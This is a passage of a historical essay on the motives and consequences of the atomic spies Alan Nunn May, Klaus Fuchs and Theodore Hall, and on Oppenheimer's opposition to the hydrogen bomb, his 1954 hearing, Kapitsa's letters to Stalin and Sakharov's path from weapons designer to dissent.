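May was a British physicist who joined his country's atomic project in the spring of 1942. In January 1943 he moved to a laboratory in Montreal and became a senior member of its nuclear physics division. He visited the Met Lab in Chicago several times in 1944. Groves later told a senator that May had learned more at its reactor site than any other British physicist. Groves did not suspect him, but refused him another visit in the spring of 1945 because he did not like May knowing so much.

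The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the US Congress, reprints Groves's letter and newspaper reports of May's trial. Early in 1945 a Soviet officer visited May at his Montreal flat. May gave him a written report on atomic research and small stolen samples of two kinds of uranium, which another officer flew to Moscow. That September Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk, defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa with papers that exposed May. The British police arrested May in March 1946. He pleaded guilty, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. He served about seven.

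In his statement to the police, May called the affair "extremely painful" and said he had done it only as a contribution to "the safety of mankind". His barrister compared him to a doctor who discovers something useful and feels obliged to see that all mankind benefits. The judge answered that he could not understand how anyone in May's position could have the "crass conceit" to make such a decision.

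May said almost nothing more about his spying until the last weeks of his life, when he dictated a longer account. In it, according to The Independent's *Alan Nunn May* (2003), he admitted for the first time that he had belonged to the Communist Party. He had first contacted Soviet intelligence while he was in Britain, after reading a secret American report that Germany might be able to spread radioactive poison over a large area. The report was wrong, but May thought the Russians were in more danger than the West and ought to know. In Canada he went much further, borrowing secret documents from the laboratory's library so that a Soviet agent could copy them, and he continued after Hiroshima.

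### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs fled Germany in 1933 and finished his training in Britain. The British interned him in 1940 with Max Perutz, another refugee scientist, who recalled in the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* that Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party because the Social Democrats resisted the Nazis so weakly. In 1941 Fuchs joined Peierls's atomic work in Birmingham. When he learned what it was for, he approached the Soviets himself. Britain's National Archives date his offer to 1942, while History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* dates his first disclosures to 1941.

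Fuchs had far better access than May. From December 1943 he worked in New York on the main process for separating uranium, and in 1944 he moved to the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Hans Bethe, who ran the division, called him one of its most valuable men, so Fuchs was helping to build the American bomb while he described it to the Soviet Union. He returned to Britain in 1946 to lead theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory, and last passed on information in early 1949.

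By then American codebreakers were reading old Soviet cables, and one cable pointed to Fuchs. The New York Review of Books notes that this clue alone would hardly have supported a prosecution. But in January 1950 Fuchs confessed to a British interrogator, and a court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison.

In the part of the confession read at his trial, Fuchs said he had had "complete confidence in Russian policy" and had believed that the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to death. He did not mention an American monopoly. Another extract, The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, shows that at first he meant only to tell the Soviet authorities that work on a bomb was going on. They asked for details and he supplied them, including the principle of the plutonium bomb, which he considered the worst thing he had done. After the war he began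 to doubt Soviet policy and, he said, to hold some information back.

### Theodore Hall

Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at eighteen and became the youngest physicist on the Manhattan Project. In late 1944, aged nineteen, he wrote down the principle of the plutonium bomb for Saville Sax, his former Harvard roommate, and Sax took the paper to a Soviet officer in New York. The Los Angeles Times' *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets* (1999) reports that Hall later gave papers to a courier, Lona Cohen. The Nuclear Museum adds that he also passed information about the hydrogen bomb from Chicago after the war.

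The FBI questioned Hall and Sax in 1951. The agent in charge was convinced Hall was guilty but could not find enough evidence to charge him. In 1962 Hall moved to Cambridge, England, where he worked in biology. The public learned his name only when the US National Security Agency released the decoded Soviet cables in 1995 and 1996, and by then so many witnesses had died that a trial would have been very difficult.

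In 1997 he wrote a statement for Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who were about to publish *Bombshell*, a book about him. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944* reports that he did not admit to any specific act of espionage. He wrote that in 1944 he had worried about what an American atomic monopoly might lead to if a depression followed the war, and had planned one brief meeting to tell a Soviet agent that the project existed. He now thought he had been "immature, inexperienced and far too sure of myself", but he was not ashamed.

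### Mankind or the Soviet Union

The Joint Committee's staff agreed with a Canadian Royal Commission that scientists spied mainly out of communist allegiance. They granted that May in particular might have had other justifications, namely that Russia was an ally, that scientists traditionally exchange ideas, and that atomic energy might help a poor country's industry. They treated all of these as excuses. The dates and the spies' own conduct are better evidence than the staff's judgment, because the staff were writing in 1951 and were hostile enough to suggest that too little contact with the liberal arts contributed to the spying.

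Fuchs fits the committee's explanation well. He began spying when no country had a bomb, and he stopped some months before the Soviet test of 1949 because he had lost confidence in Soviet policy. If he had wanted two powers to balance each other, he would have had good reason to continue until the Soviet Union succeeded. After his release he moved to East Germany, where, according to Time's *EAST GERMANY*, he told a reporter who asked whether he was still a Marxist that his whereabouts should answer that. His confession is fairly credible about his motive, because he gave it when the police had little they could use and the motive was unlikely to impress a British judge. It is less reliable about how much he held back after the war, because that claim counted in his favour and nobody could check it.

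May could well have acted from conscience when he first had contact with Soviet intelligence, since he thought Russian lives were at risk. But his 1946 statement was misleading. He claimed that most of what he had given away was already public or soon would be, while the congressional staff pointed out that he had access to far more than anyone had published. His last account, which mentions documents borrowed from a library, confirms their suspicion. He also told the police that he had missed a meeting with a Soviet contact in London because official publication had made such secrecy unnecessary, but The Independent reports that someone had tipped him off.

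Politics explains what May did better than money does. The congressional study puts his payment at $500, while The Independent puts it at $200 and reports that he burned it. Brown's *The Viennese Connection* links him to a network of Austrian communists in pre-war England, which makes him look less like a lone scientist following his conscience. A Soviet cable printed by the Government of Canada (1946) reports that in August 1945 Norman Veall, who made glassware at the Montreal laboratory, asked May whether he should hand over information on the bomb, and that May advised him not to. This was odd advice if May believed that scientists owed the information to mankind, but a spy who wanted to stay hidden would have given it whatever he believed. May did not repent. In a statement on his release, quoted in Time's *GREAT BRITAIN*, he wrote that he had "acted rightly".

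Hall's stated motive fits the dates best, because by late 1944 an American monopoly was a real prospect. But he wrote his statement more than fifty years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when he had good reason to cite fear of a monopoly rather than communism. A review of *Bombshell* in the Los Angeles Times (1997) describes him as a communist in 1944. Even his worry about a depression was partly communist, since many on the far left expected a slump to push capitalist countries towards fascism and war. In Soviet files that the journalist Alexander Vassiliev copied in the 1990s, the officer who met Hall in 1944 reported that Hall said only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon. The officer may have exaggerated to please his superiors, but if the report is accurate, Hall objected to an American monopoly and not to monopolies in general.

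Separating the two motives may be artificial. A convinced communist in 1944 thought a strong Soviet Union was good for mankind and could sincerely give both reasons. Still, someone who counted all nations equally would have had to ask what Stalin might do with the bomb. There is little sign that any of the three asked this when they started, although Fuchs did later.

Hall and Fuchs first planned something surprisingly close to what some of their superiors wanted the government to do. Bohr had asked Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the project, and the Scientific Panel gave similar advice in June 1945. But a government could reveal that the bomb existed and then stop, whereas Fuchs and Hall, once they had made contact, were dealing with professionals who asked for more and could expose them if they refused. The congressional staff noted that Soviet officers pressed small sums on their agents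 partly to gain this leverage, and May recalled pressure that The Independent describes as close to blackmail.

### How much time the spies saved

The 1951 study estimated that spying had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The staff judged that the American project would have been that much further ahead if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviets learned by the end of 1945. The study counted four men, adding David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, and Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in 1950 and whose wartime spying the staff suspected but could not prove. Groves and Oppenheimer each thought that Fuchs alone might have saved the Soviets a year. William Laurence of the *New York Times* guessed three to ten years, while *Time* doubted that knowledge as abstract as Fuchs's had reached Moscow in usable form.

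None of these people could see what Soviet scientists had done with the information. The historian David Holloway, who had access to Soviet evidence for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that it saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The 1949 Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design, but in 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful design of its own. That suggests that working without the stolen design would not have delayed its physicists by much more than one to two years.

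Information shortens a project only if it speeds up the slowest part. In the Soviet Union, the slowest part was finding uranium and turning it into plutonium, and espionage could not supply the ore. Physicists could have worked on a design while engineers were still building the reactors. Fuchs also knew a great deal about separating uranium, but this cannot have brought the first test forward, because the first Soviet bomb used plutonium. Laurence's estimate of ten years therefore looks far too high, and even the estimate of 18 months may be too high if it refers only to that test.

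Any one spy saved the Soviet Union even less time. Fuchs would have described the plutonium bomb even if Hall had stayed silent. Two sources who did not know about each other were useful to Beria, who worried that the Americans were planting false information. But Hall's own contribution may have shortened the American monopoly by very little.

### The Smyth Report

May's claim that official publication had overtaken his secrets had some basis. The Smyth Report, the project's official history, came out days after the bombing of Nagasaki and explained in general terms how the project had made its bomb material and which methods had worked. Soviet publishers reportedly printed 30,000 copies of their translation. Many more Soviet scientists and engineers could read it than saw the stolen documents, which Beria showed to very few people.

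Groves had approved the Smyth Report partly to set a limit on what members of the project could discuss in public, and it did not explain how the plutonium bomb worked. Fuchs and Hall supplied that information. The report therefore weakens the case that May did great harm, since much of his knowledge concerned reactors, but it does little to excuse Fuchs and Hall.

The book was also available to everyone. American voters could use it to argue about atomic policy, and Szilard could complain that it revealed too much. May passed his information to a single government, which kept it secret. His barrister's comparison to a doctor who thinks a cure belongs to mankind fails because such a doctor would not give it to only one army. The director of the British project agreed at May's committal hearing that many scientists felt strongly that no one country should keep such discoveries to itself. Most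 of them expressed this by campaigning for openness. May could not have published anything during the war without also informing Germany, but that excuse no longer applied by the summer of 1945.

### Testing the parity argument

The strongest justification for spying is the parity argument, that the world is safer with two nuclear powers than with one. Andrei Sakharov later used it to explain his work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024), the journalist David Lindorff makes a bold version of the argument. He credits Hall and Fuchs with breaking the American monopoly and so creating mutually assured destruction, in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

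As a hypothetical illustration, suppose spying shortens the American nuclear monopoly by *t* years. Let *p* be the yearly chance of an American nuclear attack that parity would prevent, and *q* the yearly chance of comparable harm because the Soviet Union has the bomb early. For small chances, the gain is about *t × p* and the loss about *t × q*, for a net gain of about *t × (p − q)*.

| *t* (years) | *p* | *q* | Net change in the chance of catastrophe |
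|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2% | 1% | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| 1.5 | 1% | 2% | 1.5 percentage points higher |
| 5 | 1% | 2% | 5 percentage points higher |

The more time the spies saved the Soviet Union, the larger the effect, but only *p* and *q* determine whether that effect is good or bad. So showing that the spies ended the monopoly sooner is not enough to justify what they did.

The best evidence for a high *p* is that the United States used the bomb within a month of first testing it. But no amount of spying could have given the Soviet Union a bomb by August 1945. Without spying, the American monopoly would have lasted until 1950 or 1951 instead of ending in August 1949. That added period includes the first part of the Korean War, and in November 1950 Truman said publicly that using the bomb was under consideration. He might have been more tempted to use it if the Soviet Union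 had not had one. However, the Soviets had only a handful of bombs and could barely have reached American cities with them. Truman also had other reasons for restraint, including his allies' alarm, and he had not used the bomb during the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, when the United States still had its monopoly.

Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in early 1950 after refusing earlier requests. Some historians list the Soviet bomb among his reasons, along with the communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from Korea. If the bomb decided the matter, the spies contributed to a war that killed more than two million people. Nobody can reliably estimate *p* and *q*, but those years support the parity argument less than its defenders assume. The spies also deserve little credit for the decades without nuclear war that followed, since the Soviet Union would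 have had the bomb by about 1952 without their help.

Hall could not have known any of this in 1944. Someone who believed, like Groves, that the monopoly might last twenty years would have thought the stakes much higher. But that belief would only have made *t* larger, and Hall still needed a reason to think that Stalin was the smaller danger.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if each scientist had thought carefully about the parity argument, leaving the decision to individuals would have been a problem. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In the situation they describe, several people all want to do good, and any of them can take some step alone. Each estimates how much good the step would do, and each estimate is a little wrong. If they all act on their own judgment,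 the step goes ahead as soon as one person's estimate is favourable, even when the average estimate is strongly against it. The more people there are, the more likely it is that someone will overestimate the benefit by enough to act.

If 100 people each have an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to leak, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. By the congressional study's estimate, a few hundred of the roughly 200,000 people on the wartime projects knew enough to betray vital information. With 300 people, the chance rises to more than 99 per cent. A leak cannot be undone, so if one person leaked, the other 299 would have no say in the result. In much the same way, Joliot-Curie's decision to publish in 1939 was enough to end the plan for secrecy.

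Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the others would decide, by discussing the matter, leaving it to a vote or an institution, or at least asking why everyone else with the same information has held back. Hall described his nineteen-year-old self as "far too sure", which is what one would expect of the person who acts in such a case.

The calculation assumes that leaking was wrong. If it was right, the same arithmetic makes it more likely that somebody did the right thing. The calculation also treats the scientists' judgments as independent, but the people inclined to leak tended to share the same politics. Silence at Los Alamos was poor evidence of what people thought, since Groves's rules kept many of them from learning enough to form a view, and others may have feared prison. Hall could not have asked his colleagues about spying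 without risking arrest, but he could have learned something from those who feared an arms race as much as he did. Bohr and Szilard had excellent access to secrets, and they took their case to their own governments, with little success.

### The spy scare of February 1946

May caused almost all the political damage from the first revelations, because Fuchs and Hall were still undetected. The Canadian government kept Gouzenko's defection quiet for five months, then announced in February 1946 that secrets had reached a foreign power. Newspapers presented the affair as a plot to steal the bomb. One story of 15 February was headlined *Russia is named principal in atomic bomb intrigue*.

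The news came while Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants were drafting their plan for international control. It made the Soviet Union look like an enemy just as they were proposing to share plants and knowledge with it. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a major fall in support for international control among both officials and the public. The news also strengthened Groves, because people afraid of losing the "atomic secret" were more inclined to trust the man who guarded it. It increased support for the military's May–Johnson bill as well. Groves may have leaked some of the stories, though Zaidi and Dafoe think the leak could equally have come from the FBI or the Justice Department. Groves himself later played down the importance of the spying.

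The fear was out of proportion to what May knew. The Canadian Royal Commission concluded that nobody in Canada could have revealed how to make a bomb, because nobody there knew how. History of Rights' *Alan Nunn May* goes further, arguing that the Canadian ring never put atomic bomb research in any real danger, which seems too generous given the documents May later admitted copying. But because the details were secret, a voter in 1946 could not tell a report on reactors from the design of a weapon.

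Senators also tightened the secrecy clauses of the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act, changing a section on the "dissemination" of information into one on its "control". The Nuclear Museum blames May for the resulting ban on sharing atomic research with Britain. But the Americans had other reasons to keep their knowledge to themselves, so he is better seen as having helped those who already favoured a ban.

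The spying probably did not cause international control to fail, since Stalin was unlikely to accept foreign inspectors anyway. But it may have made him even less interested, because he had less to gain from American promises to share information when he was already receiving much of it. In February 1947 Baruch reportedly told a congressional committee that Soviet delegates to the UN talks had used phrases and asked questions that could only have come from secret American information. Americans who had argued for trusting the Soviet Union then also had to explain the apparent leak.

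Fuchs's exposure in 1950 did more harm to other refugees. Lord Goddard, who sentenced him, said Fuchs had endangered the right of asylum and asked whether Britain dared keep sheltering political refugees who might share his beliefs (*Fuchs Pleads Guilty*). Officials who had doubts about refugee physicists, as Briggs did in 1940, could now point to a real case.

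## Oppenheimer, Sakharov and the hydrogen bomb

Fuchs confessed in the last week of January 1950. On the 31st, President Truman announced that the United States would continue working on a hydrogen bomb, which was expected to be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs used on Japan. Oppenheimer had advised against it, and four years later the US government used that advice as evidence against him. Andrei Sakharov helped build a hydrogen bomb for the Soviet Union, believing that the country needed it, and only later fell out with its leaders.

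A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to heat and compress heavy forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse. Designers can make it as powerful as they like by adding more of this fuel, which is cheap, whereas the power of a fission bomb is limited.

### The General Advisory Committee's report

After the Soviet test of August 1949, Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, pressed for an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb, then called the "super". Lilienthal, who now chaired the Commission, consulted its General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired. All eight members who met on 29 and 30 October opposed the all-out effort.

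They did not oppose atomic weapons in general, and in the same report they asked for urgent studies of new plants to make more fissile material and for more work on bombs that armies could use on the battlefield. Some of their doubts about the super were technical. It would need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen made in reactors, and only a full-scale test could show whether a design worked. Even so, they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years.

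The committee thought the super was useless except against cities, partly because of how blast damage scales with energy. It expected the super to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb but to devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the two-thirds power, and 1,000 to the power of two-thirds is 100. Few targets other than large cities are big enough to justify such a bomb. The committee also saw no economic case for smaller supers, but it was wrong about this, because compact hydrogen bombs later became the standard warheads of both countries.

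Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, signed a majority annex recommending that the United States never build the super. They thought the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage, and that the super "might become a weapon of genocide". They also argued from national interest that world opinion would turn against a country that owned such a weapon, and that if the Soviet Union used one, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its large stock of atomic bombs. They hoped the United States could set an example of limits on total war by refusing to build the super.

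In a separate minority annex, Fermi and Rabi used stronger moral language than the majority, calling the super "an evil thing considered in any light". They wrote that nobody could justify its use on any ethical ground that gives dignity to a human being, "even if he happens to be a resident of an enemy country". Their motive was plainly cosmopolitan, but they proposed a weaker commitment than the majority did. They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build the weapon, and according to the main report, some members would make American restraint depend on the Soviet reply.

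Fermi and Rabi's proposal for a pledge was more practical. If nobody could be sure a super would work without testing it, the pledge needed no inspectors in Soviet factories, which Stalin had refused to accept in 1946. The United States had just detected the first Soviet atomic test from dust in the air, and Fermi and Rabi expected it could also detect a test of a super. A government could still have done the research in secret and broken the pledge when it was ready to test, but Fermi and Rabi relied on the existing American bombs to cover that risk.

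Three of the five commissioners also opposed the crash programme, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff and powerful members of Congress wanted the weapon. By the usual account, Truman's last meeting with his advisers took seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a super, and when they said yes, he said the United States had no choice. Truman never proposed the pledge to Stalin.

### Teller's case and Bethe's change of mind

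Teller had wanted to build a hydrogen bomb since 1942. His main argument was that Soviet physicists, who had just produced an atomic bomb years before most American officials expected it, could build one too. If only Stalin had a hydrogen bomb, he argued, the United States would be at his mercy. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of March 1950, Teller added that scientists should find out what nature allows and leave the American people and their representatives to decide whether to build the weapon. He had told Szilard something similar in 1945. But Teller had tried to influence that decision himself, lobbying hard in Washington before Truman made up his mind.

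Hans Bethe was tempted when Teller asked him in October 1949 to join the work on the hydrogen bomb, but he refused after Victor Weisskopf described what a war with such weapons would be like. On 4 February 1950 Bethe, Weisskopf, George Pegram and nine other physicists declared publicly that no nation had the right to use a hydrogen bomb, however righteous its cause. They asked the United States to promise never to use it first. When Bethe wrote about the weapon for *Scientific American* that spring, the Atomic Energy Commission objected to some technical details and had 3,000 copies of the magazine burned.

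After the Korean War began in June 1950, Bethe started advising Los Alamos on the hydrogen bomb. He hoped at first to show that it was impossible, and the original design did prove unworkable. But early in 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that would work. Bethe reasoned that the Russians could find it as well, and he spent much of 1952 helping to build the bomb. Fermi had already gone back to Los Alamos to do calculations.

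Bethe's public statement allowed for this, since a country can own a weapon it promises never to use first. His private refusal had gone further, and he remained uneasy about giving it up. He testified at Oppenheimer's 1954 hearing that he and his colleagues started thinking about the moral implications of the atomic bomb only when it fell on Japan (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). He had considered the hydrogen bomb's moral implications beforehand, but the parity argument persuaded him to join the project anyway.

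### The hearing of 1954

By 1953 Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December and sent him a list of charges. Most of them were about his communist friends and relatives before and during the war, and his lies to security officers in 1943 about an indirect Soviet approach. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

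A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. Roger Robb, the Commission's lawyer, questioned Oppenheimer about the 1949 report. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange in which Oppenheimer denied that the committee had meant its opposition to be unqualified and permanent. Robb then read him the sentence stating that a super bomb "should never be produced", and Oppenheimer admitted that the annex opposed the whole programme, not only a crash effort. Oppenheimer had also spoken of "surprising unanimity" in the committee. Robb produced a letter from Glenn Seaborg, the ninth member, who had been abroad during the meeting. Seaborg had written beforehand that he could not conclude that the United States should hold back.

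Robb had shown that Oppenheimer was remembering his own advice in a way that suited him. That is a fair reason to trust him less as a witness, but it is weak evidence about his loyalty. The charge rested on an inference from two facts, that he had communist friends and that he had argued against a weapon the Soviet Union would not want the Americans to have. But seven other people had given the same advice at the same meeting, and nobody put Fermi's or Conant's loyalty on trial. Conant told the board that Oppenheimer's view of the Russian threat was "hard headed, realistic, and thoroughly anti-Soviet".

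Teller testified that he did not think Oppenheimer disloyal but would feel safer if the country's vital interests were in other hands. The board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, with Ward Evans, a chemist, dissenting. All three members found him loyal, but the majority wrote that his conduct over the hydrogen bomb was disturbing enough to raise doubts about his future work, and faulted him for not supporting the programme enthusiastically. On 29 June the Commission upheld the result by four votes to one. Henry Smyth, who had written the official history of the wartime project, cast the dissenting vote.

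In the Commission's main opinion, Strauss dropped the hydrogen bomb issue and relied on Oppenheimer's character and associations. Oppenheimer's lies in 1943 were a real security problem. But the Commission had known about most of the old evidence when it cleared him in 1947, and the main changes since then were his advice on weapons and Strauss's hostility. His consulting contract was also due to expire the day after the vote, so the Commission could simply have stopped asking for his opinion. As Rabi told the board, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him period".

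Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos protested against the decision, and many of Teller's old friends shunned him for years. It is harder to know how many advisers afterwards kept unwelcome opinions to themselves. They had good reason to be careful, since an official board had held a lack of enthusiasm against a loyal man. But Rabi and Bethe, who had both opposed the crash programme and defended Oppenheimer, went on advising the government at the highest level.

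In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the Secretary of Energy, annulled the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules. The FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, for example, and Robb had used secret documents that the lawyers could not see. Granholm did not decide whether Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967, should have kept his clearance.

### Kapitsa's letters to Stalin

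Pyotr Kapitsa, who had invited Bohr to Moscow during the war, quarrelled over the Soviet bomb project at its start. In August 1945 Stalin put him on the Special Committee that ran the project under Beria. Kapitsa and Igor Kurchatov were the only scientists among the committee's nine members. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov, 1991) describes the blunt letters Kapitsa had written to Soviet leaders over the previous decade, often with success. He had helped to save the physicist Lev Landau's life during the purges and had persuaded the government to give him his own department to produce oxygen for industry.

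On 3 October 1945 Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was rude and ought "to learn more respect for scientists". He suggested that scientists should one day have the standing the patriarch once had beside the emperor. He also asked to leave the bomb project, but Stalin did not answer. On 25 November Kapitsa wrote again, comparing Beria to a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score. He wanted the project to follow a single plan, look for a cheaper way to the bomb, and require a scientist's signature on administrators' orders.

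Rumours of the letters circulated for decades, and some people believed that Kapitsa had refused to build the bomb on grounds of conscience. Kozhevnikov thinks he wanted to run the project. Kapitsa complained that he felt responsible for the whole project yet had "no power to do things my way". He raised no moral objection to the weapon in either letter, though a letter to Stalin was an unlikely place for one. Kozhevnikov's explanation also fits Kapitsa's later conduct, since after his fall he tried to interest the government in the military uses of his new research. His son Sergei told PBS that his father and Beria were rivals.

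Stalin released Kapitsa from the bomb project in December. Kurchatov spent an evening in the Kremlin with Stalin, Beria and Molotov in January 1946, and his notes mention doubts about whether Kapitsa and three other leading physicists were working for the good of the Motherland. That summer a commission that included Kapitsa's technical opponents condemned his oxygen machines, and by August he had lost his department and his institute. He spent the next seven years doing small experiments at his country house. Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, carried out the order to dismiss him and then quietly asked another institute to employ him. Kapitsa regained his institute in 1955, two years after Beria's arrest.

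### Why Sakharov built the weapon

Sakharov had less choice about joining the project than the American physicists did, but he needed little persuading. He had twice turned down invitations to work on the atomic bomb because he preferred pure physics. In 1948 the government told his supervisor, Igor Tamm, to study the hydrogen bomb with a small group, and Tamm included him. Sakharov soon thought of a new design that surrounded an atomic bomb with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1953, and its yield was about twenty times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

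The first of the two reasons Sakharov gave for the work was patriotism. A weak heart had kept him out of the army during the war, and at Arzamas-16, the secret weapons centre, he felt he owed his utmost to a poor country that was paying heavily for the project. He later wrote that "a true war psychology" had possessed the scientists. He was more loyal to his country than to communism, and refused to join the Party because of its past crimes.

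Sakharov's other reason was the parity argument. Von Hippel (2017), in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, points out that American weapons scientists justified their work the same way. Bethe and Sakharov may both have been right that it was dangerous to let the other side build the weapon first, but as long as both acted on that argument, neither country had a point at which to stop.

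### Counting the victims of tests

Sakharov's doubts began with the radioactive fallout from his own bombs. Shortly before the 1953 test, the scientists realised they had forgotten the people living downwind, and the authorities had to move thousands of them. In November 1955 the shock wave from a test of a more powerful design killed a soldier and a small child. At the banquet that night Sakharov raised his glass and hoped that their bombs would only ever go off at test ranges, never above a city. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin answered him with a crude joke. He meant that the scientists' job was to build the weapons, and that the military would choose the targets.

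In 1957 American newspapers reported on a "clean" hydrogen bomb that would produce almost no fallout. Sakharov answered in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (1958) that any such bomb would still release neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. People would absorb this carbon for thousands of years. He assumed that even a tiny dose carries a proportionately tiny risk, so that he could add up the harm over everyone who would ever receive it.

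| Step in the estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Dose per person from one megaton, added up over the life of the carbon-14 | 0.00075 roentgen |
| Multiply by a future population of 30 billion | 22.5 million person-roentgens |
| Multiply by one hereditary illness per 10,000 person-roentgens | About 2,200 victims |
| Multiply by 3 to include cancer and other harm | 6,600 victims |
| Multiply by 1.5 to include other fallout | About 10,000 victims |
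| Multiply by 50 megatons, his figure for all tests so far | About 500,000 victims |

Von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, checked Sakharov's estimate against modern figures. Countries had already tested about 95 megatons by the end of 1957, and atmospheric tests eventually totaled about 440. Scaled up to that total, Sakharov's method gives 3 million victims from carbon-14 alone. Modern estimates of dose and cancer risk give between 1.3 and 5.2 million. The agreement is partly luck, because Sakharov greatly overestimated the future population and underestimated the risk of cancer. He also started from hereditary disease, which researchers have not been able to demonstrate among the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors. Both estimates depend on the assumption that harm is proportional to dose even at very small doses, which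 nobody can check directly because the extra cases are too few to detect among all the others.

In the same year, Teller published a book that treated the danger as trivial. He put the dose from tests at about a hundredth of what people received from other sources, and the loss of life expectancy at about two days, far less than from smoking. Teller and Sakharov could have agreed on the risk to an average person and still disagreed about the tests. Sakharov replied to such arguments that two world wars had added less than 10 per cent to the century's death rate, yet this did not make war normal. He also thought the victims had no defence, since many lived in neutral countries or were not yet born, and nobody could ever prove that a test had caused a particular death.

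If testing made a nuclear war even slightly less likely, it might have saved more people than it harmed. Sakharov took this argument seriously while he still believed the tests were necessary for parity. His objection was strongest when a test had no clear military purpose, and from 1961 he thought many tests had none.

### Khrushchev's answer

Sakharov's 1958 article was hardly an act of dissent, since Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, approved its publication. Khrushchev had just suspended Soviet tests and wanted to embarrass the Americans. He resumed testing that autumn against Sakharov's advice, and then both sides stopped for almost three years. When Khrushchev announced new tests in 1961, Sakharov objected again. Khrushchev told him in front of senior officials to leave politics to those who understood it, and said that he himself would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people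 like Sakharov.

Sakharov went on designing weapons. He worked on the 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded that October, which he estimated would eventually harm half a million people. In 1962 he learned that the government planned to test two almost identical bombs, and he tried everything he could to stop the second test. When it went ahead, he put his head on his desk and wept. According to *Patriotic Work*, Max Perutz's review in the London Review of Books, Khrushchev and Leonid Brezhnev sat on either side of him at a Kremlin banquet that same year and hugged him in thanks for his services.

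Sakharov did succeed once. When talks on a complete test ban stalled over inspections, he urged the Soviet government to accept a ban that left out underground tests, and it signed one in 1963. The idea was not new, and the Cuban missile crisis had made the Soviet and American governments more willing to agree, so the timing of his advice may have mattered more than the advice itself.

### The letter of 1967 and the essay of 1968

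In July 1967 Sakharov sent the leadership a secret letter arguing that the Soviet Union should accept a US proposal that neither side build defences against ballistic missiles. If one side builds a defence, the other must assume that it might work and build more missiles to overcome it. A government that trusts its own defence may also be more willing to risk a war. *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense* (Bonner, 1999), a letter by his widow, adds that he would have allowed a small system to stop a few missiles from an outlaw state. His reasoning was still about parity, but it now led him to oppose a new weapon system.

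Sakharov enclosed an article and asked permission to publish it in a Soviet newspaper, to help American scientists "curb their hawks". The leadership refused. The refusal seems to have affected him more than the earlier defeats, because he had used the proper channels and written as an expert with the Soviet Union's interests in mind.

Early in 1968 Sakharov wrote a much longer essay, *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*, and made no attempt to hide it. The Sakharov Foundation's *Fifty Seven Years Ago* recounts that his secretary at Arzamas-16 typed it and that he read parts to Yuli Khariton, the centre's scientific director, who was terrified. Sakharov warned of thermonuclear war, pollution and overpopulation, and hoped that capitalism and socialism would gradually grow more alike. He argued that no country could be safe in the long run unless people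 everywhere were free to discuss what their governments were doing. Bohr had made much the same argument in 1950, and the country he most wanted to open was the Soviet Union, where Sakharov was now writing.

The *New York Times* published the essay that July, and publishers printed more than 18 million copies within about a year. The government barred Sakharov from Arzamas-16 at once and removed him from weapons work in 1969. Moscow had agreed in June 1968 to negotiate on missile defence, but Bonner concedes that nobody has found evidence that the essay contributed. Moscow made that decision before the essay appeared in the West, so only the letter or the copy the KGB already had could have influenced the leaders.

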